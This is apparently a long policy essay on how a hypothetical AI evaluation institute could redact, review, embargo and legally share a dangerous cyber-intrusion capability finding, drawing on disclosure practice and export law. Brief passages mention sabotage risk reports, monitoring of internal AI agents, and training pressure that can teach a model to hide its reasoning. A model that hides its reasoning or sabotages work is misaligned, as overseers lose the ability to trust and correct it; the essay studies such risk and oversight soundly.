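The institute should never cut the scoring rule from its report, because the same score can mean different things under different rules. It gives its model ten attempts at each task. If one success is enough to complete a task, a model with a 6% chance of success on each attempt would complete 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46% of the tasks. If at least five successes are needed, a model that scores 45% is a far more reliable intruder. Stating the rule takes one sentence and doesn't help an attacker.

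McCaslin and colleagues also let an author withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if the author gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement about it. An author may remove most of a sample question as long as readers can still see how hard it is. In their own example, a question about a pathogen, they remove the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but keep the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

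The standard grades how fully a test is reported, not how well it is designed, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. Full reporting is still useful because it lets outsiders see the bad design.

Earlier in 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) had found many of these details missing from companies' reports on models that are now out of date. Companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Google reported no results for Gemini 1.5 without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not define how often it refused. OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete, with scores both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies give government bodies the details they could not safely publish.

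Readers also need to know what score the researchers decided, before seeing the result, would be worrying. Companies may not have decided this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 developers, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept.

### California's redaction rule

California law sets rules for redaction. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the character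 of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

These rules cover what the developer removed and why. According to the firm's summary, they don't require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted report with the full one, or the developer to tell readers what they can no longer check.

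Some of the permitted grounds would not suit an agreement between rivals. A government that hid an intrusion programme inside an exempt institute could truthfully cite national security for every cut. An institute could call any elicitation method a trade secret, including the safe ones. An agreement could instead allow cuts only where publication would make serious misuse more likely, or would reveal personal details or another company's secrets. It should also require the institute to keep the full text until after the restriction ends. Under a five-year retention rule, if the board kept renewing a restriction for six years, the institute could delete the text before anyone outside could compare it with the published version.

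### Who should make the cuts

Under the Californian rule, the developer decides what to redact, although it has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators write the report after working inside the company. They compare four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the evidence. They recommend the detailed report, partly because developers and evaluators may disagree about what belongs in a summary. For example, a developer might want to omit a near miss because it did no harm.

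In their scheme, the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for cuts. The cuts may cover security details, legally privileged material, commercial secrets and other companies' confidential information, but not findings that make the developer look bad. The evaluators keep control of the text. Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but those with the worst results would have the most reason to use it. Charnock and colleagues ultimately recommend that developers not be able to block publication.

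Evaluators have so far accepted weaker terms. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. In a wider report on several companies, METR left out some context without marking each omission. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had cut from another report involving OpenAI, including long extracts from a model's reasoning and details of METR's questions to the company. Sato said none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone, but readers have to take that on trust.

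A third arrangement leaves the developer to write and cut the report but gives an outsider both versions. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own accord. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged the cuts by four tests:

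- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind;
- whether they agreed with its stated reasons;
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any cut mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete. METR also asked for a summary of one cut passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between two models. Anthropic added some of this information to the public version.

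METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redactions in the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic justified four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found no intellectual property in one of the four, but accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic justified the fifth on public safety grounds, and METR thought the company should also have mentioned operational security. METR agreed that publishing any of the five passages in full would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to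 the public's understanding of the risk, but thought the company could have released part of one.

A reviewer who reads both versions can confirm that a cut is fair but may be unable to confirm that the missing passage is true. For the pilot report, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training the newer model. Comparing the versions also can't reveal what the author left out of both. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its tests of Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR mentioned this in its review, but it did not assess whether each such fact belonged in the report.

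The reviewer's text can also be cut. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say throughout that a review was under way. It did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. Finally, the author can change the report after the review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of planned changes to another Anthropic report before they appeared in the public version, and promised a further review if the final wording changed its opinion.

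The institute could combine the last two arrangements. Its staff would write both versions, and the model's developer would have ten working days to point out errors and dangerous details. The review board's testing specialist would then compare the final texts and publish a signed statement on METR's four tests. She has already read the method, so using her adds no new risk of a leak. Neither the institute, the developer nor any government should be able to stop her from publishing it.

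### The invented report, line by line

The table shows how the institute might cut its report. All the particulars are invented.

| Full report | Published version | What readers can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and digital fingerprint | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Threat: which criminals, which companies, the steps of the attack and the likely losses | "Criminal groups could use the model to break into company networks" | Whether the tasks resemble the likeliest attacks |
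| Level set before testing: above 30%, the model needs stronger safeguards | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Text of all 200 tasks | Number of tasks, the five classes, and one typical task without its technical details | Whether the other 199 are realistic |
| Scoring: ten attempts at each task, with at least five successes needed | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Prompts, software tools and the order in which staff used them | "600 hours of work on prompting and added tools; no retraining" | Whether another team would get the same result |
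| Refusals for each kind of request | "Changes in refusals do not explain the rise" | Which requests the model refuses |
| Result: 20 tasks with the old method, 90 with the new one; margin of error 38% to 52% | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Results for each class, including 34 of 40 tasks in one | Removed | Where the model is strongest |
| No human comparison, because the only people available had written the tasks | Unchanged | Nothing |
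| Known weakness: nobody was defending the simulated networks | Unchanged | Nothing |
| 2,000 transcripts | Number of attempts and chip-hours used | Whether the model did the work unaided |

The least flattering lines, about the missing human comparison and the undefended networks, stay in the redacted report unchanged. They describe weaknesses in the study, and an attacker gains almost nothing from reading about them, so the specialist should object if the institute cuts either.

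Beside each cut, the institute would print the reason, the last column of the table, and, once the board's rules allow it, the specialist's name. It could also print a cryptographic commitment to the full report, so that when the restriction ends and the full text is published, anyone could check that it matches the original.

### Do two readers reach the same judgement?

A redacted report works if its readers reach the same judgement as someone who has read the full text. METR's fourth test comes close to checking this, but a reviewer who has read the full text may find the redacted version more convincing than a newcomer would. The institute needs readers who have seen only the redacted version. They are easy to find, since that version will soon be public.

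The specialist could answer a few questions using the full report, and ten network defenders could answer the same questions using the redacted version. The comparison might look like this, with invented answers.

| Question | Full text | Cut text, middle answer of ten |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the model can break into undefended networks like these? | 90% | 85% |
| How likely is another team with the method to score at least 40%? | 85% | 55% |
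| How likely is it that twice the effort would raise the score above 60%? | 15% | 45% |
| Should the developer strengthen its safeguards now? | Yes | Yes |

Both groups would give the developer the same advice, but readers of the cut text are much less sure that the result would hold up, and they expect that more effort would raise the score further. The institute could narrow both gaps without releasing the method by adding that inspectors watched staff rerun 20 random tasks and found the results consistent, and that the last 150 hours of elicitation had raised the score by only two tasks. The defenders would then answer again.

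One specialist may be more confident than other people. To measure this, the inspectorate could give all 11 readers the full text of an old report whose restriction has ended. If her figure is usually ten points higher than the others', a five-point gap on the new report means little, while a 30-point gap probably comes from the redactions.

Agreement is not enough, because readers of the cut text may just have believed the conclusion. The inspectorate should therefore also prepare a report on a bad study, such as one with trivial tasks, and cut it by the same rules. If nine in ten readers of the full text reject the study but only two in ten readers of the cut text do, the format hides bad work, even if it did well on the honest report. McCaslin and colleagues ran a simpler check on their standard by having five people score the same two model reports. This helped show whether readers agree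 on what a report contains, but not whether they draw the right conclusion from it.

### How redacted reports go wrong

Readers can sometimes recover a missing detail by combining documents. The institute withholds the results for each class because the model completed 34 of the 40 tasks in one of them, and criminals could use that result to decide where to focus. It does publish the total for all five classes, which is 90. If the developer then reports that its model completed 12, 15, 9 and 20 tasks in the other four classes, anyone can subtract their sum, 56, from 90 to get 34. The developer and the institute could prevent this by withholding the same two classes, since subtraction would then give only their combined total. The inspectorate should keep a file of everything already public about each finding and check every new release against it.

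An institute may release several versions of one report. After testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report, gave some METR staff a redacted version, and described the work publicly. If an institute makes different cuts for different audiences, a person with two versions may be able to fill the gaps in each from the other. Each version for a wider audience should therefore contain only material that is also in the version for the narrower one. The institute should also use the same mark for every cut, whatever its length, because a 40-word blank where the method should be suggests a short prompt.

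Redaction can also remove the evidence that a method was weak. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its longer document on the model showed that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Anthropic had not redacted anything, and METR found the discrepancy by comparing the two public documents. If Anthropic had cut its account of how it collected the answers, the result would have looked unanimous. Companies should therefore cut only the dangerous content of their evidence, and never the account of how they gathered it.

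A summary is of little use if it repeats the conclusion instead of giving evidence. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its tests of Llama 3.1 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse was one sentence long. Meta said it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do, and readers could not tell whether it had tested the model with or without its safeguards. A summary should contain at least one fact that could turn out to be false. Readers can question almost nothing in "An expert found the tasks realistic." If they read instead that "a network specialist read 20 tasks chosen at random and judged 18 realistic," they learn how much she checked and how often the institute fell short, without learning what any of the tasks were.

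## Delaying publication until a danger is fixed

The invented institute has published its 45% score, but the review board still has to decide when, if ever, to release the elicitation method behind it. People who find software security flaws face a similar decision. Many follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

### From private report to publication

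The finder sends a private report to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The vendor commonly acknowledges it within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. The vendor then confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder keeps the details under embargo until a deadline, normally 45 to 90 days after the report, and then publishes them.

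CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates such reports. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC mainly argues that finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It also thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help. It publishes sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. If the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

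Two other organisations shortened their deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in software from Google and other companies, had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a simpler rule under which the team publishes a fixed number of days after reporting the flaw. Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own deadline in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

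| Organisation | Deadline after the report | Main grounds for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Attacks under way; very serious or trivial flaws; repairs that need a new standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Attacks under way; details already public; vendor asks for publication; rare special cases |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | 14 more days for a vendor making progress; 7 days in total if attacks are under way; flaws that are unusually hard to fix |

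### Do deadlines speed up repairs, and does publication cause attacks?

CERT/CC bases its policy on experience and gives no figures for repair times. Project Zero and Anthropic base theirs on how attackers now work. None of them compares similar flaws with and without a deadline, so their policies are weak evidence that deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster.

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. Some worried that a very short deadline would make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones from other sources. Others feared that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying, so Project Zero is shortening it in stages. An AI developer could likewise neglect a more dangerous weakness to meet the deadline for fixing the one the institute found.

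The evidence on attacks is mixed. According to Silvanovich, attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another 30 days protects few users. In November, attackers soon exploited a newly reported flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. But Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), which covers that case, also reports that CISA had listed only about 200 (0.2%) of this year's roughly 95,000 catalogued flaws as exploited. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and a method for breaking into many kinds of network may be more like the 200 exploited flaws than the rest.

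An embargo helps only while attackers don't have the information. OpenSSH's developers say that in a number of cases a researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. They will now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Anthropic also reports more rediscovery, but neither gives a rate. The table shows how much the rate matters, using invented monthly chances that criminals will discover a secret for themselves.

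| Chance of discovery each month | Still secret after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 78% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 28% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 3% |

The earlier assumption of a 20% chance that criminal groups devise the institute's method within a year is close to the first row. If better AI models raised that chance to the level in the third row, a 90-day embargo would fail more than half the time.

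### Claude Mythos Preview and the repair queue

In 2026, AI models found software flaws much faster than people could repair them. In the spring, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Through Project Glasswing, it also gave the model to about 50 partners to search their own products. Tom's Hardware reported that, at the launch, fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found had been fully patched.

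Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had disclosed to them, or 14%. The company said the number was low because most of the 90-day window remained, some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them, and too few people were available to do the work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

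The first reason weakened over time. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws, about 12%. That was 1.7% of the full list of 37,966 candidate flaws, many of which nobody had yet checked.

Part of the problem may be the number of flaws waiting to be fixed rather than the difficulty of each repair. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. The 5,087 reports average between seven and eight per project. If one volunteer fixed them one at a time, at two weeks each, the last patch would be ready after about 15 weeks, too late for even a 90-day deadline. This estimate is rough because many of the flaws are minor and the reports did not all arrive together.

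Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic said in May that customers using one of its tools had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not depend on volunteers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the cyber researcher Marcus Hutchins expects the shorter deadlines to make things worse for maintainers and thinks they will eventually "burn out and give up".

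Two details of Anthropic's programme matter for an AI agreement. First, the deadline runs from the date a flaw is reported, so a confirmed flaw can wait for months before its embargo starts. By November, maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed, and Anthropic says limited capacity is holding up many of the others. Second, Anthropic did not enforce its own deadline. On 16 November, it acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

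Secrecy rules can also hinder defenders. Glasswing partners at first could not share their findings outside the programme. In May, Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026).

In June, about 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites, a joint team that shares the work of handling security reports for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules. An executive order that month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the US Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and set priorities for repair.

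The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. It can coordinate repairs but not require them, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. Coordination would help most with duplicated reports and poor priorities, but it would not add maintainers to projects run by a single volunteer.

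### Who repairs a dangerous capability?

Each step in software disclosure has an equivalent for the institute's finding, though some fit badly.

| Step | Software flaw | Capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | To the vendor | To the model's developer, network defenders and the inspectorate |
| Acknowledgement | Vendor confirms the flaw | Developer reproduces the higher score |
| Repair | Vendor issues a patch | Developer strengthens safeguards; defenders harden networks |
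| Deadline | Publication after 30 to 90 days | Board decides again on a fixed date |
| Publication | Full technical details | Whatever is no longer dangerous |

If people can use the model only on the developer's computers, the developer is the obvious vendor. Unlike most software companies, it can change the safeguards for every user at once, without anyone installing anything. Attackers also can't study the change the way they study a published patch, although they will notice new refusals.

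The same method may work on other companies' models, which makes those companies vendors too. CERT/CC often warns vendors whose products are not affected, and the institute could likewise start by telling other developers only that stronger elicitation may reveal abilities their tests have missed. It would then need to share the method only with developers whose models respond to it, which limits how many people read it.

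Deciding whether a flaw has been fixed is hard even for software. Project Zero often had to write to a vendor several times about a single report before they agreed. It will still tell vendors if it thinks a flaw remains, but its publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw has been fixed. The institute can't ignore this when setting a publication date, because publishing a method that still works could do more harm than good, however long the developer has had to fix the problem.

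On the earlier figures, publishing the method would bring defenders and checkers gains of $6 million, and misuse would cost $200 million. Under the decision rule, publication is worthwhile once it would raise the probability of misuse by less than 3 percentage points. Before any repair, the method raised the score by 35 points, from 10% to 45%, and publishing it would have raised the probability of misuse by 9.5 points. If the two increases are proportional, publication becomes worthwhile once the method raises the score by no more than 11 points, to about 21%.

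The institute could rerun the test with the stronger safeguards in place. A result of 42 tasks out of 200 would be 21%, but the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so the true figure could easily be higher. A limit of 30 tasks, or 15%, would leave room for that error. The retest should use new tasks of the same kinds, and the staff should spend time adapting their method, as an attacker would. The limit rests on a crude assumption of proportionality, so the board should treat it as a starting point.

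### Public weights and knowledge that nobody can patch

If a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are available to download, the developer can strengthen only its own copy and later versions. Most of the repair then falls to defenders, with thousands of network operators working at different speeds.

Even then, a software-style deadline might be justified if publication led operators to protect themselves. An operator who learns of an unpatched flaw can switch off the affected program. But to act on the institute's finding, operators only need to know that a freely available model can break into networks like theirs, which kinds of weakness it exploits, and what would stop it. The institute should publish that information early and withhold its method.

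In biology, there may be nobody who can fix the danger. If a model could help someone make a pathogen for which no vaccine exists, a deadline would put pressure on nobody, and publication would help mainly attackers. The restriction should stay in place while people work on countermeasures, and it should be reviewed on fixed dates. Project Zero and CERT/CC both allow for slow fixes, and Project Zero made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. But both assume that a fix is possible.

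### The 12-month suggestion

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that private information about how to exploit a specific model could be shared more widely once the developer has patched the weakness, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. It made this suggestion for biology tests and doesn't explain why it chose 12 months. The same document advises against publishing findings that reveal an exploitable weakness until someone has fixed it, so it seems safest to read the 12 months as the wait before sharing with more experts rather than with the public.

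A preset publication date prevents a developer from extending secrecy by never finishing the repair. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by then, in which case the method may no longer work on anything. But time alone makes a method safe to publish only if attackers already have it. On the earlier figures, publishing without a repair meets the 3-point limit once the board is more than 85% sure that criminal groups already know the method. That would take 12 months if the groups had about a 15% chance of discovering it each month, 18 months at 10%, and nearly eight years at 2%.

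Twelve months is also long when the flaw a method exploits can be fixed. Anthropic's new window for serious flaws is 30 days, and waiting another 11 months after a successful retest would keep the method from scientists for little reason. In biology, 12 months may be far too short. If the weights are public, a year's delay can make publication more dangerous, because cheaper training will let more people build models on which the method might work.

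A better use of the deadline is to trigger a compulsory review. If the board finds that the developer is still working on the repair, it can set a new deadline. If the developer has stopped, the public should learn that the developer missed the deadline. This puts pressure on the developer without revealing the method.

Project Zero has shown how to announce an embargo without explaining the flaw. It began publishing the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of each report, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that it reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

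Even that would reveal too much about a dangerous-capability evaluation in its first week, because an entry would show that the institute had found something. The institute could instead wait until the day it publishes its fixed-format report, which makes the score public anyway, and then add the developer's name and deadline beside the cryptographic commitment to its full report.

### When the recipient is a government

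Some rules give governments early notice of flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours through a single EU platform, according to *Policy Pulse*. This limits what a government can gain from a report, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. But an official could still pass it to an intelligence service that didn't know about it, and the service could use it until users installed a patch.

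The hypothetical finding would not trigger this duty, because nobody has attacked a real network. An AI agreement would need reports before any such attack, while the method is still secret and a government has more to gain from it.

Gold Eagle has the same problem, though it is voluntary. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, a spy agency, when it set up the clearinghouse. The executive order lists repair among the clearinghouse's tasks, but doesn't forbid agencies from exploiting a reported flaw before it is patched. According to *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, in Biometric Update, much will depend on who can see the information, whether the store of information becomes a target for spies, and what happens when a company wants to delay disclosure. The order provides no independent oversight to settle such disputes.

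CISA now runs the US platform for coordinating disclosures. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that the platform replaced one that CERT/CC had hosted since 2020. Foreign vendors may be less willing to discuss an unpatched flaw on a US government computer than on a university's, even though CISA's job is defence and nothing in the announcement suggests misuse.

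Nobody could verify a ban on governments using what an institute reports, but an agreement can limit how long they have to use it. If the institute tells the developer and the authorities on the same day and the developer strengthens its safeguards 31 days later, a government has about a month to use the reported method on that model. If the authorities could delay the developer's report by 90 days, the government would have about four months. No government should therefore receive the method before the developer does, or be able to delay the developer's report.

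Sharing the full method with a model's developer may itself be dangerous. If the institute had tested a model from the rival country, for example, sending the method to its developer could mean sending it to the rival government. The institute could first report only the score, the kinds of task affected and the sort of safeguard that failed. If the developer could not repair the model with that information, it could ask the inspectorate for a supervised demonstration.

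### A dated embargo for the invented institute

In this example, people can use the model only on the developer's computers, and the staff confirm their method in the first week of March 2027. All the dates are invented.

| Date | Action | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Institute tells the developer, the network-defence agency and the inspectorate | Inspectorate sends the report as soon as it learns of the finding |
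| 9 March | Developer acknowledges the report and names a contact | Inspectorate contacts the developer's chief executive |
| 19 March | Board restricts the method for six months | Method stays restricted until the board rules |
| 5 April | Developer finishes stronger safeguards | Up to two extensions of 14 days |
| 19 April | Institute retests; 30 or fewer of 200 new tasks counts as fixed | Developer learns which classes of task failed and tries again |
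| 30 April | Institute publishes the fixed-format report, with the 45% and the developer's deadline | Inspectorate publishes it |
| 3 June | Board considers releasing the method if the retest succeeded | Method stays restricted, and the public register shows that the developer missed its deadline |
| 19 September | Restriction expires; board renews, loosens or ends it | Restriction continues for one month while five new members take over |

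The delay period starts when the staff confirm the method, and they have a week to report it, so a backlog at the institute can't push back the later dates. The 30 April report comes out on the project's declared closing date even if the repair is late, so readers can't infer anything from its timing.

To get an extension, the developer has to show what it has done, what remains and why it needs more time. Good reasons would include a safeguard that blocks legitimate security work, or a repair that several developers have to make together. A product launch, embarrassment or an unexplained request from a government would not be enough. The inspectorate should record each extension and its reason in the public register once the fixed-format report is published.

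If criminals start using the method or someone else publishes it, the board should meet within seven days instead of waiting until June. The board may then release whatever helps defenders most. The developer can ask for early publication, as vendors can under Project Zero's rules, but the board should decide, because the method may still work on another company's model.

If the weights were public, the safeguard deadline of 5 April would apply only to the developer's own service and its next version. The network-defence agency would have until that date to issue advice to operators. The June review would cover how many critical networks had acted on that advice, and the board would probably keep the method restricted after September.

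Each time the board renews a restriction, it should record which fix it is waiting for, who is responsible and when it expects a result. It should renew at most twice while waiting for the same fix. After that, it should either release the method or declare in the public log that nobody can currently fix the danger. If it makes that declaration, the restriction would continue with a yearly review, and each review would need new evidence about what attackers already know.

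## Export controls and secrecy law on AI findings

The embargo in the invented example gives the institute a week to tell the inspectorate about its elicitation method. If the institute is in the United States and the inspector is a foreigner, telling her may count as an export, and the institute could break the law by obeying the agreement. American export rules don't cover research that its authors are free to publish, so restricting publication to keep the method from criminals can also bring it under export control.

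### When talking to someone is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology that can have both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports technology or source code when it sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. Officials call a release inside the country a "deemed export", which counts as an export to the person's home country, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees.

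Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released when a foreigner inspects something that reveals it, or learns it in conversation or in writing. A foreign inspector who reads the method in a locked room and takes no notes has therefore received it, just as if the institute had mailed it to her. Keeping the method on site guards against theft but does not avoid the export rules.

The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. If the institute gave a foreign colleague in the next office a finished tool, that would not be a deemed export. Showing her the tool's source code would be, even though an attacker might well prefer the finished tool.

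BIS's *Part 734* cautions that an item can be "subject to" the regulations without needing a licence. The requirement depends on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Many unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence.

### Research that its authors are free to publish

One kind of information that falls outside the regulations is unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. This includes a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign editor or reviewer, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

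The results of fundamental research also fall outside export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Lawyers call this the fundamental research exclusion. LBNL, a US government laboratory in Berkeley, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if a sponsor must approve publication or if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

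The exclusion for fundamental research rests on a 1985 presidential directive, which says the government should classify such research, when federally funded, if national security requires controlling it. Research that was not classified was supposed to stay open. An AI agreement would need an option between classification and openness, because many findings would be too dangerous to publish but would have to be shared with foreign inspectors.

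BIS allows a few kinds of review before publication. A university may check that a paper would not damage its patent rights, a sponsor may check for its own trade secrets, and federal laboratories may use their normal clearance systems. If researchers voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review, the results count as intended for publication once the researchers release them in line with that review. The list does not include review by an international board that may withhold a method for six months because criminals could use it.

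Once researchers decide to keep a result restricted, it becomes subject to export regulations, and it remains so until every restriction has ended. The State Department's separate rules for military items are similar. Under the wording Stony Brook University reproduces, university research does not count as fundamental research if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results.

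An institute could post its whole method on a public website without an export licence, but might need one to show the same method to a single foreign inspector. A director who feared prosecution would therefore have a legal reason to publish the method, even though that is more dangerous, or to report nothing.

The draft treaty would make the problem larger. *Article VIII*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires governments to make controlled research available to a division of the inspectorate. Every party to the treaty has a representative in that division, so an American laboratory that showed it a restricted method could be exporting the method to all of those countries at once.

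### The invented institute under American rules

Suppose the institute is in the United States. Of its 11 staff, eight are citizens, one is a permanent resident, and two are on work visas, one from Germany and one from India. The inspector who needs to read the method is Brazilian. The institute has agreed to obey the review board.

On the earlier timetable, the staff report the method on 5 March and the board restricts it on 19 March. When the exclusion ends depends on how lawyers read the rules. On a lenient reading, the staff intend to publish until the board stops them, so the exclusion lasts until 19 March, and the German and Indian colleagues and the Brazilian inspector may all learn the method before then. On a strict reading, the staff were never free to publish because they accepted the board's authority when they took the exemption. The two colleagues may then have been receiving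 controlled technology since the project began. Drafters should state which reading applies so that an institute does not have to guess.

The parts of the finding would have different legal positions after the ruling.

| Part | Likely status | Could the Brazilian inspector see it without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and score | Outside the controls if nobody can block publication | Yes |
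| Threat model | Mostly not "technology" | Probably |
| Method | Subject to the regulations | Depends on the control list |
| Tasks | Subject, if they include restricted software | Depends on the control list |
| Full logs | Subject, since they record working intrusions | Depends on the control list |
| Log summary | Times and computing use reveal no technology | Yes |

Export regulations do not cover information that is not "technology." A statement that criminals might attack hospitals is not covered because it does not explain how to build or use anything, but a detailed sequence of attack steps might be covered.

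The control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software" (roughly, software that defeats a computer's protections to take data or control). Lawyers could argue about whether a way of prompting a model is covered. The entry exempts telling people who are responsible for fixing a vulnerability. The model's developer and the network-defence agency would probably qualify, but an inspector who only checks compliance might not.

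If the method does need a licence, the timetable no longer works. The government has up to 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president, so an application filed on 5 March could remain open until 3 June, when the board was due to consider releasing the method. Commerce may also consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments, so officials in a defence ministry could learn the method before the inspectorate did. The embargo was supposed to prevent a government from getting the method early or delaying the report, but the licence procedure would allow both.

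The institute can reduce the number of exports by showing inspectors less. An inspector learns no technology if she watches staff rerun 20 tasks and sees only which ones succeed, or if she receives a result from a secure enclave. The earlier rule that inspectors read the method only when other checks leave a doubt would therefore limit exports as well as leaks.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled material supplied for it. If the developer gives the institute confidential technical details for its tests, the German and Indian staff may need permission to read them even if every result is public.

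### Which AI technology the United States controls

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded it and removed the entry for model weights from the control list. A model may still be subject to export regulations, and officials may use other powers.

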